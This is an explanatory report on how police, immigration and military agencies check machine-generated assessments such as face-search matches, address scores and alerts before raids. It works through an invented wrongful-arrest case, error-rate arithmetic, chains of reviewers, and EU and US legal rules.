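# Human oversight of raids authorised on machine-generated assessments

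## How a machine assessment becomes a raid

Police forces, immigration agencies and armies increasingly base raids, arrests and strikes on machine-generated assessments. These are outputs of automated systems which indicate that a person, place or event may warrant action. Human oversight is the checking that people do after a system produces an assessment and before anyone uses force.

Machine assessments take five main forms. A match links an image, usually of a face, to a named person's record. A score assigns a number to a person or place. For example, ELITE, a tool Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), rates from 0 to 100 how likely someone is to be at a given address, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain*. An alert flags an event as it happens, such as a gunshot or a wanted face passing a camera. A list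 gathers or ranks many people or places. Generated text is prose from a language model, such as a summary of a case file.

Agencies use these outputs in three settings with very different rules. In American criminal policing, a judge normally has to approve before officers enter a home. In immigration enforcement, the agency largely issues its own warrants. In military operations, a commander approves the target and no court takes part. But the steps are much the same in all three. Someone collects data, a system produces an assessment, an officer treats it as a lead, investigators look for corroboration, an official authorises the operation, a team carries it out, and afterwards somebody may examine what happened. Along the way, the file tends to lose details that a later checker would need, including the uncertainty, the age of the data and the name of the tool.

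In a hypothetical case, a man in a cap robs a pharmacy at gunpoint one evening, and the camera over the door records a blurred face, half turned away.

### From the camera to a name

Garvie (2023), in a guide for defence lawyers, splits a face search into five steps, each of which can introduce its own errors: choosing the image, choosing the database, editing the image, running the algorithm and reviewing the candidates. In the pharmacy case, the detective picks the least bad frame and sends it to a state analysis centre. An analyst there brightens it, sharpens the jawline and searches six million driver's licence photographs. If the robber has no licence in that state, every face the search returns will be someone else's. Editing can also cause errors, because the software cannot distinguish what the camera recorded from what the analyst added. Garvie lists real searches in which investigators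 pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones.

The software returns twenty faces in rank order. The analyst rules out the top three (one man is seventy, and two live at the far end of the state) and settles on the fourth, a man named Weller, whose similarity score is 0.79. His photograph and the address listed with it are both seven years old.

Garvie thinks this human comparison, which agencies often present as the safeguard, may be the riskiest step of all. People compare unfamiliar faces badly, experienced officers do no better than anyone else, and the algorithm has already filled the screen with lookalikes. An arrest record shown next to a candidate's photograph can also influence the choice. Some agencies add a second reviewer. Under the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026), analysts at this state police unit should send likely candidates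 to a colleague for peer review. If the colleague agrees, the analysts check the person's background against the known facts of the case before they pass on a name. Weller's analyst asks a colleague, who sees her choice before he looks at the faces and agrees with it.

The centre then sends the detective a name, a licence photograph and an address, but not the other nineteen faces, the edits or the score.

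Combining the same information into a single score can obscure it, even if no one deletes anything. The ELITE address score depends on the source of the address and the age of the record, according to 404 Media's account of the user guide, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts. A middling score could therefore mean an old record from a good source or a recent one from a poor source.

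### The lead, and what would corroborate it

A lead is information that justifies further investigation but not yet an arrest, a search or a raid. Police forces state clearly in writing that a face match is only a lead. Garvie notes that the Michigan State Police print this in capitals at the top of their search reports. The New York Police Department's patrol guide has a similar rule.

The label alone has not stopped officers from arresting the wrong people. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, wrote to the state's police that in most of the known wrongful arrests that followed a bad match, the police had received such a warning and went ahead anyway. Because this covers only cases that went wrong, it cannot show how often officers heed the warning.

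A lead should be corroborated by evidence that does not depend on the machine's output. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, offers a useful test, which is to set aside the algorithm's suggestion and ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence.

Weller's detective looks at his social media pages and finds a picture of him in a similar cap. He then shows the pharmacy's cashier the licence photograph among five others, and she points to Weller and says she is fairly sure. Her identification depends on the search, though it feels like separate evidence. She was shown Weller's face only because the search picked him, and it picked him because he looks like the man on the camera. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the American Civil Liberties Union making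 this argument in a Florida lawsuit. The union adds that police choose the other faces in a photo line-up to resemble the candidate rather than the culprit, so an innocent candidate may well be the closest likeness to the culprit in the line-up.

A line-up after a match is much weaker evidence than it looks, though it can still add information if the witness remembers something the camera missed, such as a scar. Weller's phone records or a fingerprint from the counter would pass the test. So would a call to his employer, whose time sheets put him on a night shift forty miles away, but the detective does not make that call.

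### Authorisation

Authorisation is the decision to allow a raid, arrest or strike, made by someone with the legal power to do so. For American police the standard is probable cause, meaning facts that give a fair probability of crime or of finding evidence. A judicial warrant comes from a judge or magistrate who is independent of the agency requesting it. The officer swears a written statement, called an affidavit, and the magistrate bases the decision mostly on it.

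The detective writes in his affidavit that investigators identified Weller "through investigative databases" and that an eyewitness confirmed the identification. Both statements are accurate. The magistrate cannot ask about the blurred frame or the three faces ranked above Weller's, because she does not know there was a ranked list.

Police reports often leave out the software that identified a suspect. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition. Officers had often written that they found suspects "through investigative means", or had credited a witness or a colleague. A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed him to a man whom the software had in fact picked out. In Coral Springs, Florida, the police department attached a message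 to each search result telling officers not to document the lead. Several departments argued that a lead is not evidence and that reports need not list every tool. That would be a fair answer if the other evidence in the file were sufficient without the match. The omission also keeps the magistrate from considering whether the match needs corroboration. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

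Weller's magistrate approves the arrest and a search of the address in four minutes. Her signature would be the same whether she reviewed the application or only signed it off. Review means re-examining the evidence in a way that could change the decision, while sign-off is a recorded approval, whether or not anyone re-examined the evidence.

*Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), a study by three researchers at the University of Connecticut and Brigham Young University, used system time stamps to measure how long judges spent reviewing 33,465 electronic warrant applications in Utah. The applications were of all kinds, not only those that began with a machine assessment. Judges approved more than 93% on the first attempt and more than 98% eventually. The median time to open, read and decide an application was three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. After allowing for length and complexity,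 the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed, or not read in full, at least half of the warrants they approved.

Utah's judiciary rejects this. Its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, and it says it warned the researchers of errors in their data almost a year before they published, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with a mean, since the same set of reviews can have a median of three minutes and a mean of twelve if a minority of them run very long. The 98% approval rate is harder to interpret than the review times, because it could result from rubber-stamping or from careful judges receiving only strong applications from the police.

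Even a careful review can miss an error. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville judge who signed an arrest warrant after a thin investigation. The face search had correctly identified the man in the photographs, but somebody else had taken his pictures from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. A second look at the match would therefore have missed the mistake.

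Immigration officers mostly use a different document, the administrative warrant. An official of the executive branch signs it, and no neutral party reviews it at any point, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (2026), a group that supports immigrants' lawyers. *Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ICE officers carrying a photograph of somebody else stopped a man in Brooklyn and wrote an administrative warrant only 13 minutes later. A judge later ordered his release.

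The center's lawyers, citing a long line of court decisions, hold that such a warrant lets officers arrest the named person but not enter a home without consent or an emergency. In May 2025 the acting director of ICE, Todd Lyons, told agents that they could enter without either to arrest people with final deportation orders. The government suspended that policy after the homeland security secretary announced a legal review in March 2026, but has not withdrawn it. In June a federal judge in Washington ruled that the claimed suspension was not enough reason to pause one lawsuit, according to *Judge Denies Pause In ICE Warrantless Entry Suit* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). A Boston judge had not yet ruled in another lawsuit as of early December, according to *ICE podría entrar en casas sin orden judicial* (La Opinión, 2026).

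Exigency is an emergency that lets officers act without first obtaining a warrant, and alerts tend to involve emergencies. Officers who hear that a system has detected gunfire may go straight to the door without anyone's authorisation, so any checking has to happen on the way.

Military operations involve no magistrate, but time can shrink in the same way. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used the Maven targeting system to get information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that once took hours or days, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026).

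### At the door, and afterwards

The arrest team for the pharmacy case gets one page with Weller's name, photograph and address, the offence of armed robbery, and a note that the weapon was not recovered. The missing weapon gives the officers good reason to prepare for a gun. The page no longer mentions any uncertainty, so they have no reason to wonder about the camera angle. At six in the morning they break down the door of a flat that Weller left five years ago and handcuff his sister, who lives there now. She gives them his number, and they arrest him when he arrives.

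The officers who carry out a warrant often belong to a different agency from the one that sought it, and sometimes work in another state. Fox News' *Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says* covers a case in which police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought the warrant and US marshals arrested the woman in Tennessee. An arrest team can check that it has the person named in the warrant, but it is in no position to check whether investigators identified the right suspect.

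Nine days later the time sheets clear Weller and the prosecutor drops the charge. The analysis centre should learn through after-action review what its search led to. Indiana's policy partly provides for this. Under it, the centre logs every query, audits the system at least once a year and investigates alleged errors. It also removes people "confirmed to be innocent" as soon as it receives notice, but someone has to notify it. In the invented case the detective closes his file and calls no one, so the centre's records still show a search that produced an arrest.

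Weller could complain himself if he knew about the search, but defendants seldom know. In Miami, where police searches led to at least 186 arrests over four years, The Washington Post found that only 1 in 16 of the people arrested had learned that officers used the software. According to Garvie, few if any agencies have rules for keeping the records, so they may be gone by the time a defence lawyer asks for them.

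### What "a human made the decision" leaves open

Agencies often answer criticism of these tools by pointing out that a human made the decision. In Weller's case, seven people made decisions that could have stopped the raid: the analyst, her colleague, the detective, the cashier, a police supervisor, the magistrate and the leader of the arrest team. Three of them had looked at the blurred frame. Only the analyst and her colleague had seen the other nineteen faces, and the colleague already knew which one she had picked. The rest relied on the people before them, and each approval made the next one easier to give.

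Saying that a human makes the decision is even less informative when the tool is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. This is true by definition, whether staff go back to the original evidence or routinely approve recommendations without checking it. Distinguishing between these practices requires knowing what the reviewers could see, how long they had, whether they had the power to refuse, and how often they refused.

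Officials can miss a machine's error even when they have the evidence in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with less checking than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they act on wrong output. A raid on the wrong person after a false match can be an error of commission, even if a conscientious official looked at the image.

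The US Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE as a source of "normalized address data" that should not serve as a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions, so the tool is not subject to the stricter rules for high-impact AI. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) contrast this description, in *From Records to Raids*, with reports and sworn testimony that officers use ELITE to choose people and neighbourhoods to target. They found no public information on what human review, if any, takes place between ELITE's output and an arrest.

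## What a match, a score or an alert says about a person

Face search software only measures how closely one photograph resembles others and sorts them by similarity. But Weller's detective took the name supplied by the analysis centre to mean that the software had recognised the robber.

### What a face search returns

The software finds the face in the camera image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It already holds a template for every photograph in the database, or gallery. It compares the new template with each stored one, gives every pair a similarity score and ranks the photographs from most to least similar to the camera image.

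A setting determines which faces the analyst then sees. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes two options. With a threshold, the system returns only faces that score above a chosen minimum, and may return none. That suits aircraft boarding, where staff have no time to study candidates. Without a threshold, it returns the highest-scoring faces, however low their scores. NIST considers this appropriate for police investigations because people review the candidates afterwards.

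A search that returns a fixed number of candidates always ranks someone first, even when the culprit has no photograph in the gallery. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, puts the algorithm's false-alarm rate for such a search at 100%. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the union and three other groups filed in support of the defendant, reports that the software returned at least eight photographs in one Ohio case. In another case, a Detroit police employee testified that searches there could return as many as 500.

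An analyst usually cannot tell whether the culprit is in the gallery. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose estimating this from the top candidate's other photographs. These should also rank near the top if he is the person on camera, but be scattered further down if he is a chance lookalike. A classifier trained on these ranks gave useful predictions for clear mugshots and for images degraded by blur, low resolution or sunglasses. The method works only if the gallery holds several photographs of the candidate.

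### Why a similarity score is not a probability

NIST says similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match". Each developer chooses its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high on its scale. Another developer's 2014 algorithm scored the same pair at 0.56 and failed to match them. On that scale, one in 500 pairs of strangers would score that high.

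Even a score on a known scale does not account for the size of the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that the top scores tend to rise as a gallery grows, because it contains more similar people. Suppose only one pair of strangers in a million would reach Weller's 0.79. The analyst searched six million licence photographs, so about six strangers would reach it by chance. If the robber is also in the gallery, Weller is one of about seven people with such a score. If the robber is not, all of the people with such a score are innocent. Likewise, the 93% match that police in Florida reportedly had for Robert Dillon did not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the culprit.

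Other outputs are similarly limited. An address score such as ELITE's concerns a record that links a person to a place. As Biometric Update points out, it cannot establish that the person is inside at a given time. A gunshot alert means that sensors picked up a sound resembling gunfire, and officers still have to find out whether anyone fired a gun and, if so, who.

### How many alerts are right

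Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats. It detects 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 threats and about 100 of the other 99,990 people. The share of alerts that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.083, or about 8%.

If a system screens 100,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats, and it flags 90% of the threats and clears 99.9% of the innocent people, it will produce about 109 alerts, of which 9 are right. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, yet an officer who acted on the alerts would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. This happens because real threats are so rare among the people screened, which is called a low base rate. Better detection would barely help, since even if the system caught all 10 threats, only 10 of its 110 alerts, or 9%, would be right. But if 1,000 of the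 100,000 people were real threats, the same system would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, and 90% of its alerts would be right.

Corroboration can help in ways that better detection cannot. Suppose officers check the 109 flagged people against a source independent of the system. The source correctly identifies 80% of real threats but also wrongly implicates 5% of innocent people.

| Stage | Real threats | Other people | Share who are real threats |
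|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the system's alert | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| After an independent source agrees | 7.2 | 5 | 59% |
| After a copied source agrees | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The independent source is 16 times as likely to point to a real threat as to an innocent person (80 ÷ 5). This number is called the likelihood ratio. When the source agrees with an alert, it multiplies the odds that the alert is right by 16, here from 9:100 to 144:100. A copied source has a ratio of 1 because it agrees with the original about everybody, innocent or not. For example, five address databases containing records bought from the same broker provide no more evidence than one.

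A line-up built from a face search falls in between. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested such line-ups with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. The students studied photographs of a man and then looked at six faces, one at a time. Some line-ups included the man, and in others the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike an algorithm found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots.

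Students picked the right man 55% of the time when he was present. They picked the innocent lookalike in 8% of line-ups when he came from the smallest gallery, 9% when he came from the middle one and 20% when he came from the largest. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of almost 7 for the smallest gallery and less than 3 for the largest. For the alerts above, a ratio of 2.7 would raise the share that are correct from 8% to only about 20%.

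The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and its participants were students, not robbery victims, who had handled photographs for a few minutes. Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but the difference between the largest and the smallest could have been due to chance. Real galleries are far larger than any in the study. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs. Indiana has since barred police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

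### Poor input, and what face search can do with it

The 8% in the example comes from a system that works as designed. Real assessments also go wrong because of poor input, outdated records, wrong inferences, and invented or mistranslated text. Each of these problems needs its own check, because a reviewer who looks at a face again will not learn that an address is five years out of date.

Face search is now extremely accurate on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15% of searches. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first even when he searched with a picture of himself in full profile. He thinks a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored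 photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited.

Shop cameras often record poor-quality images. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured the effect of image quality using computer-generated faces, which they could degrade one step at a time. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, and searched for each face in a gallery of 167. Misses rose as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives were much rarer and peaked when the images were close to their original quality. Cuellar and colleagues find this worrying because investigators are least likely to question a match on a clear picture. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

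Other researchers have found that bad images can also produce false matches. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a different person, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, notes that heavy blur or very low resolution can raise the false-positive rate. The results may differ because Cuellar and colleagues used one algorithm, a tiny gallery with few lookalikes, and one defect at a time. A blurred pharmacy still that is also dark and shows the face half turned away is a harder case than any they tested.

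When face recognition software gives police a fixed number of candidates, an error that a laboratory would record as a miss can lead them to arrest an innocent person. If blur keeps the right face off the list, the software fills the space with another stranger, and the analyst may pick a stranger from the list.

False alarm rates can differ between groups even when the images are good. NIST searched with high-quality, visa-style photographs and found that one algorithm produced false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, the rate for any group was at most three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the gap arose because the gallery held over three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a false match. NIST therefore warns against applying these figures to other galleries, but they do show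 that the size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm.

### Stale records

A record can be correct when a clerk enters it but out of date by the time an officer relies on it. Weller's licence address was accurate for two years, then wrong for the next five. Outdated data reportedly also contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Photographs also become outdated, especially those of young people. Grother gives results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. When the stored picture showed someone in their early teens, searches with a photograph taken ten years later missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60.

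Errors from stale records are often the easiest to prevent, because checking may take only the record's date and a phone call. But the person deciding whether to authorise the raid has to be given that date.

### Wrong inference

Sometimes the data are accurate but the conclusion does not follow from them. Around 2016, police in Fresno, California, used software called Beware to assess people and addresses while officers were on their way to emergency calls. It searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media posts, then assigned a threat level of green, yellow or red. Its maker, Intrado, treated the scoring method as a trade secret.

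The Washington Post reported in January 2016 that a city councillor, Clinton Olivier, had asked the police chief at a public hearing to look him up. Olivier was rated green, but his home was rated yellow. A police official suggested a previous resident might be the reason. Olivier objected that officers would treat whoever walked out of the house as the threat.

If the official was right, the rating was based on an outdated record, but a current record would not have solved the problem. Officers can learn little from a warning about an address about which of its residents, guests or carers will open the door. An officer who saw only a colour also could not tell whether it came from a conviction for violence or from an angry post. The police chief said he planned to have the colour ratings turned off.

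### Invented and mistranslated text

Software that writes or translates can introduce a statement that is not in the evidence. In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him leaning on a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer read the original before the arrest, and police questioned the man for several hours before releasing him.

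The bulldozer probably made the mistranslation more believable, since attackers had used such vehicles before. Any Arabic speaker could have caught the mistake in seconds by reading the original caption. Text invented by a language model is harder to check because there is no original to compare it with. To expose a claim like the one in a British police report about a football match that never took place, somebody has to look for a source and realise that none exists.

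### Why laboratory accuracy is not the error rate of arrests

In 2020 Detroit's police chief, quoted in the ACLU's brief, estimated that face recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it alone. That estimate can be reconciled with NEC's miss rate of 0.15%, because NIST calculates miss rates only from searches for people who are in the gallery, while police also search for people who are not.

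In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches with an algorithm that never misses a culprit who is in the gallery. The culprit is in the gallery in 600 of the searches, and the analysts choose the right face every time. In the other 400 they should choose nobody, but in 100 of them they choose a lookalike. One in seven of the resulting 700 leads therefore points to an innocent person. The real numbers would vary with the crime, the gallery and the analysts.

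Estimating wrongful arrests from false leads also requires knowing how often detectives find independent evidence, how often they arrest without it, and how many mistakes come to light. The ACLU counted at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States by April 2026. That may be few compared with all the searches police have run, but it is a minimum, since defendants seldom learn about the searches.

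### Witnesses and informants also make mistakes

Supporters of face search can fairly reply that police have always relied on fallible sources. In the Notre Dame experiment, when the right man was in the gallery, 30% of students failed to pick anyone and another 15% picked the wrong face. When he was absent, about 40% picked somebody even with the smallest gallery. Forensic science has a poor record too. The ACLU's brief cites a national registry in which false or misleading forensic evidence contributed to the wrongful conviction in 29% of exonerations since 1989.

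Cuellar and colleagues go further and argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite a false-positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, against 0.1% for fingerprints and about 1% for firearms, though they acknowledge criticism of the studies behind such figures. However, the face recognition figure comes from NIST tests in which software compares one pair of photographs at a time, and it means one false match per million pairs. At that rate, the analyst's search for Weller's robber produced about six innocent matches.

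Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but thinks people may do better with someone they know well, or when a small feature such as a mole rules a candidate out. A neighbour who recognises a man on the pharmacy video is therefore a much stronger source than a cashier who saw him for thirty seconds.

A fair comparison would follow complete investigations of similar crimes. In one group, police would use a face search, an analyst and their usual checks. In the other, they would use the tips, witnesses and informants available without the search. Researchers would include cases where the culprit was not in the gallery, and count wrongful arrests and missed culprits in both groups. They would have to treat a witness who views a line-up after a face search as part of the search procedure.

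## Who checks the assessment before a raid

Up to seven people can stop an ordinary American police raid that began with a machine-generated assessment, but few of them see the evidence that would give them a reason to.

| Role | Usually sees | May refuse to | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Camera image, ranked candidates, scores | Pass on a name | Most of the case file |
| Investigator | A name, a photograph, the case file | Seek a warrant | The other candidates, the edits, the scores |
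| Supervisor | The draft affidavit, the detective's summary | Send the application on | The original image, unless they ask for it |
| Prosecutor | The draft affidavit, sometimes the file | Approve the application or bring charges | The tool, if the reports omit it |
| Judge | The sworn affidavit | Issue the warrant | Anything the affidavit leaves out |
| Tactical commander | The warrant, a risk form, the layout of the building | Send the team, or force an entry | How police identified the suspect, the age of the address |
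| Officer at the door | A briefing sheet, the building, whoever answers | Go in, if the place is plainly wrong | Almost all the evidence |

Practice varies between forces, and in a small department one officer may fill several of these roles.

Only the analyst can use the full list of candidates to decide that none is good enough to report. Any gallery will be missing some culprits, so an analysis centre that never reports "no good candidate" is probably reporting some people who just happen to look like the culprit.

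The investigator has the best chance of catching a wrong lead. He can ask the analyst for the other faces the search returned, call an employer or watch the address for a morning. But he is also the most likely to have settled on a theory of the case. His supervisor has less invested in that theory and can ask to see the camera frame beside the licence photograph, which takes a minute. A supervisor who reads only the draft affidavit sees only what the investigator chose to include.

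In some places a prosecutor has to approve warrant applications. Elsewhere detectives go straight to a judge, and the prosecutor first sees the case after the arrest. Involving prosecutors early can help because they must think ahead to a trial, where a defence lawyer may ask how the police came to suspect the defendant.

The judge is the most independent of the seven but hears only the police side. She may question the officer under oath, ask for more evidence or turn the application down. She has no investigators of her own. Time stamps from Utah suggest that many judges decide within minutes, though the time stamps are disputed.

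Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Payton v. New York* (1980), an arrest warrant lets police enter the suspect's own home if they have reason to believe he is inside. *Steagald v. United States* (1981) requires a separate search warrant before they look for him in someone else's home, unless they have consent or there is an emergency. The magistrate in Weller's case did approve a search of the flat, but the affidavit gave the address and omitted the age of the record.

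Officers at the door may notice things that nobody else could, such as the name on a letterbox or a woman who says the suspect moved out years ago. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), police with a warrant for a third-floor flat did not realise the floor had two, and they searched the wrong one. The Supreme Court excused the mistake as reasonable but held that officers must stop once they know, or should know, that they may be in the wrong place. This rule does not help an innocent man whose address is correct on the warrant.

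### Forms that rate the danger

Many American police forces have detectives fill in a risk form before anyone serves a warrant. The form, often called a threat matrix, assigns points to things that could make the entry dangerous, such as a violent offence, a gun, a criminal record, barred windows or dogs. If the total is low, detectives or patrol officers serve the warrant. If it is higher, they may have to consult the tactical commander, and above a set threshold the tactical team serves the warrant instead.

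A hypothetical form might give Weller 10 points for a violent offence, 10 for the use of a firearm and 5 because police have not recovered the weapon. The total of 25 reaches the threshold for a tactical team. All of those points describe the robber, and they count against Weller only because the detective believes he is the robber. If the match is false, the score would lead police to send a heavily armed team to a home for reasons unrelated to anyone who lives there, and an innocent person will face more force the more violent the crime was.

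These forms have the sensible purpose of protecting officers and keeping tactical teams away from minor arrests. They rate how dangerous the entry would be if the police had the right suspect and address, but they do not check either. A completed form can look like a further check, even though the detective who wrote the affidavit often fills it in from the same file. Some forces use a separate checklist on which an officer has to confirm the address.

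### Why a second check can add nothing

Suppose that police receive 1,000 leads, of which 200 are wrong, and that each checker catches 70% of the errors. The first checker lets 60 wrong leads through. If the second starts from the original evidence, and her mistakes are unrelated to his, she lets through 30% of those 60, which is 18. The share of all leads that end in a wrongful raid is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

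If she simply follows the first checker, all 60 go through, and the share is 6%. The file has two signatures either way.

Most second checkers fall somewhere in between. Two conscientious people looking at the same blurred frame may make the same mistake because the two faces are alike. If the second checker catches only 30% of the errors that the first one missed, 42 wrongful raids remain. Weller's analyst made things worse by telling her colleague which face she had chosen. She could have given him the frame and all twenty candidates and let him choose for himself.

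What each person checks also matters. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong leads have the wrong face and the other 100 an old address. Two independent reviewers who both compare faces let through 9 of the wrong faces and all 100 old addresses, 109 in total. If one compares faces and the other checks addresses, each misses 30, so the total falls to 60, preventing 49 wrongful raids without extra staff.

Reviewers also reject some correct leads. If each rejects 5% of the 800 correct leads, one reviewer would reject 40 and two independent reviewers would reject 78 between them. The second reviewer therefore prevents 42 wrongful raids but loses 38 more correct leads. That seems worthwhile for most crimes, because a detective can bring a rejected lead back with more evidence. All these rates are assumptions, and reviewers may catch fewer than 70% of wrong leads when they have to compare unfamiliar faces.

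### What European law requires

On paper, the European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring independent checks. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that identify people remotely by their faces. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or ignore the output. For remote biometric identification, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

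The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Lawmakers may therefore exempt the agencies most likely to force entry because of a match. Even where the rule applies, the Act does not clearly require the second person to reach an answer without knowing the first person's. Its preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic log of both verifications could be enough.

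Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded images for a suspect or a convicted person need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed in court. They must get it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence, so a search like the one for the pharmacy robber would probably be exempt. Even when authorisation is required, it covers the use of the software and does not approve an arrest.

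Two other parts of Article 26(10) would matter more to someone like Weller. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output, and they must document each use in the police file. A European detective therefore could not leave the search out of the file altogether, as some American officers have done.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sets out the new timetable for the part of the Act that contains both articles, so the delay covers both. Lewis Silkin also notes that not every AI system in law enforcement counts as high-risk, so an address score or a gunshot alert may fall outside these rules even after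 2027.

Until then, the main general safeguard is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 data protection law for police. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person or harm their legal position, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

The ban's weak point is the word "solely", because an agency can argue that approval by any official takes a decision outside the ban. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. The case concerned the general data protection law, which has a similar ban, and it is not settled how far the reasoning applies to police work.

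### What American rules require

No comparable federal statute governs American police. Federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

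Each agency decides whether its own system meets the definition of high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The Department of Homeland Security placed ELITE outside the high-impact category, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can challenge that classification. The definition also gives agencies an odd incentive to maintain that officers never rely mainly on a tool, because that position exempts the agency from the duty to check how officers use it. The memorandum does not cover city and state police.

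Military rules leave a similar gap. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how long a person must look at a target or what they must see. Because the directive concerns weapon systems, it generally does not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve and strike with a separate weapon.

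The boundary is somewhat unclear because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking them. A target list on a headquarters screen serves much the same purpose but is not part of a weapon. Commanders who use such a list must still follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement, but the directive's special tests and reviews for weapons do not cover the list.

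### When nobody outside the agency checks

Todd Lyons's memo of 12 May 2025 let ICE officers force their way into some homes without an outside check, using only Form I-205, the administrative warrant for a person with a final deportation order. Officers first had to knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a reasonable opportunity to open the door, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

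The memo reversed a position that the Department of Homeland Security had held for years. In 2007 its secretary, Michael Chertoff, told a senator that a removal warrant does not give the same authority to enter a home as a judge's warrant. ICE's basic training in 2021 taught officers that a removal warrant alone does not authorise a search. ICE did not share the memo widely, but new recruits learned to follow it instead of written training materials that contradicted it, according to a whistleblower complaint covered in The Independent's *ICE agents can now forcibly enter homes without judge’s warrant, memo says*.

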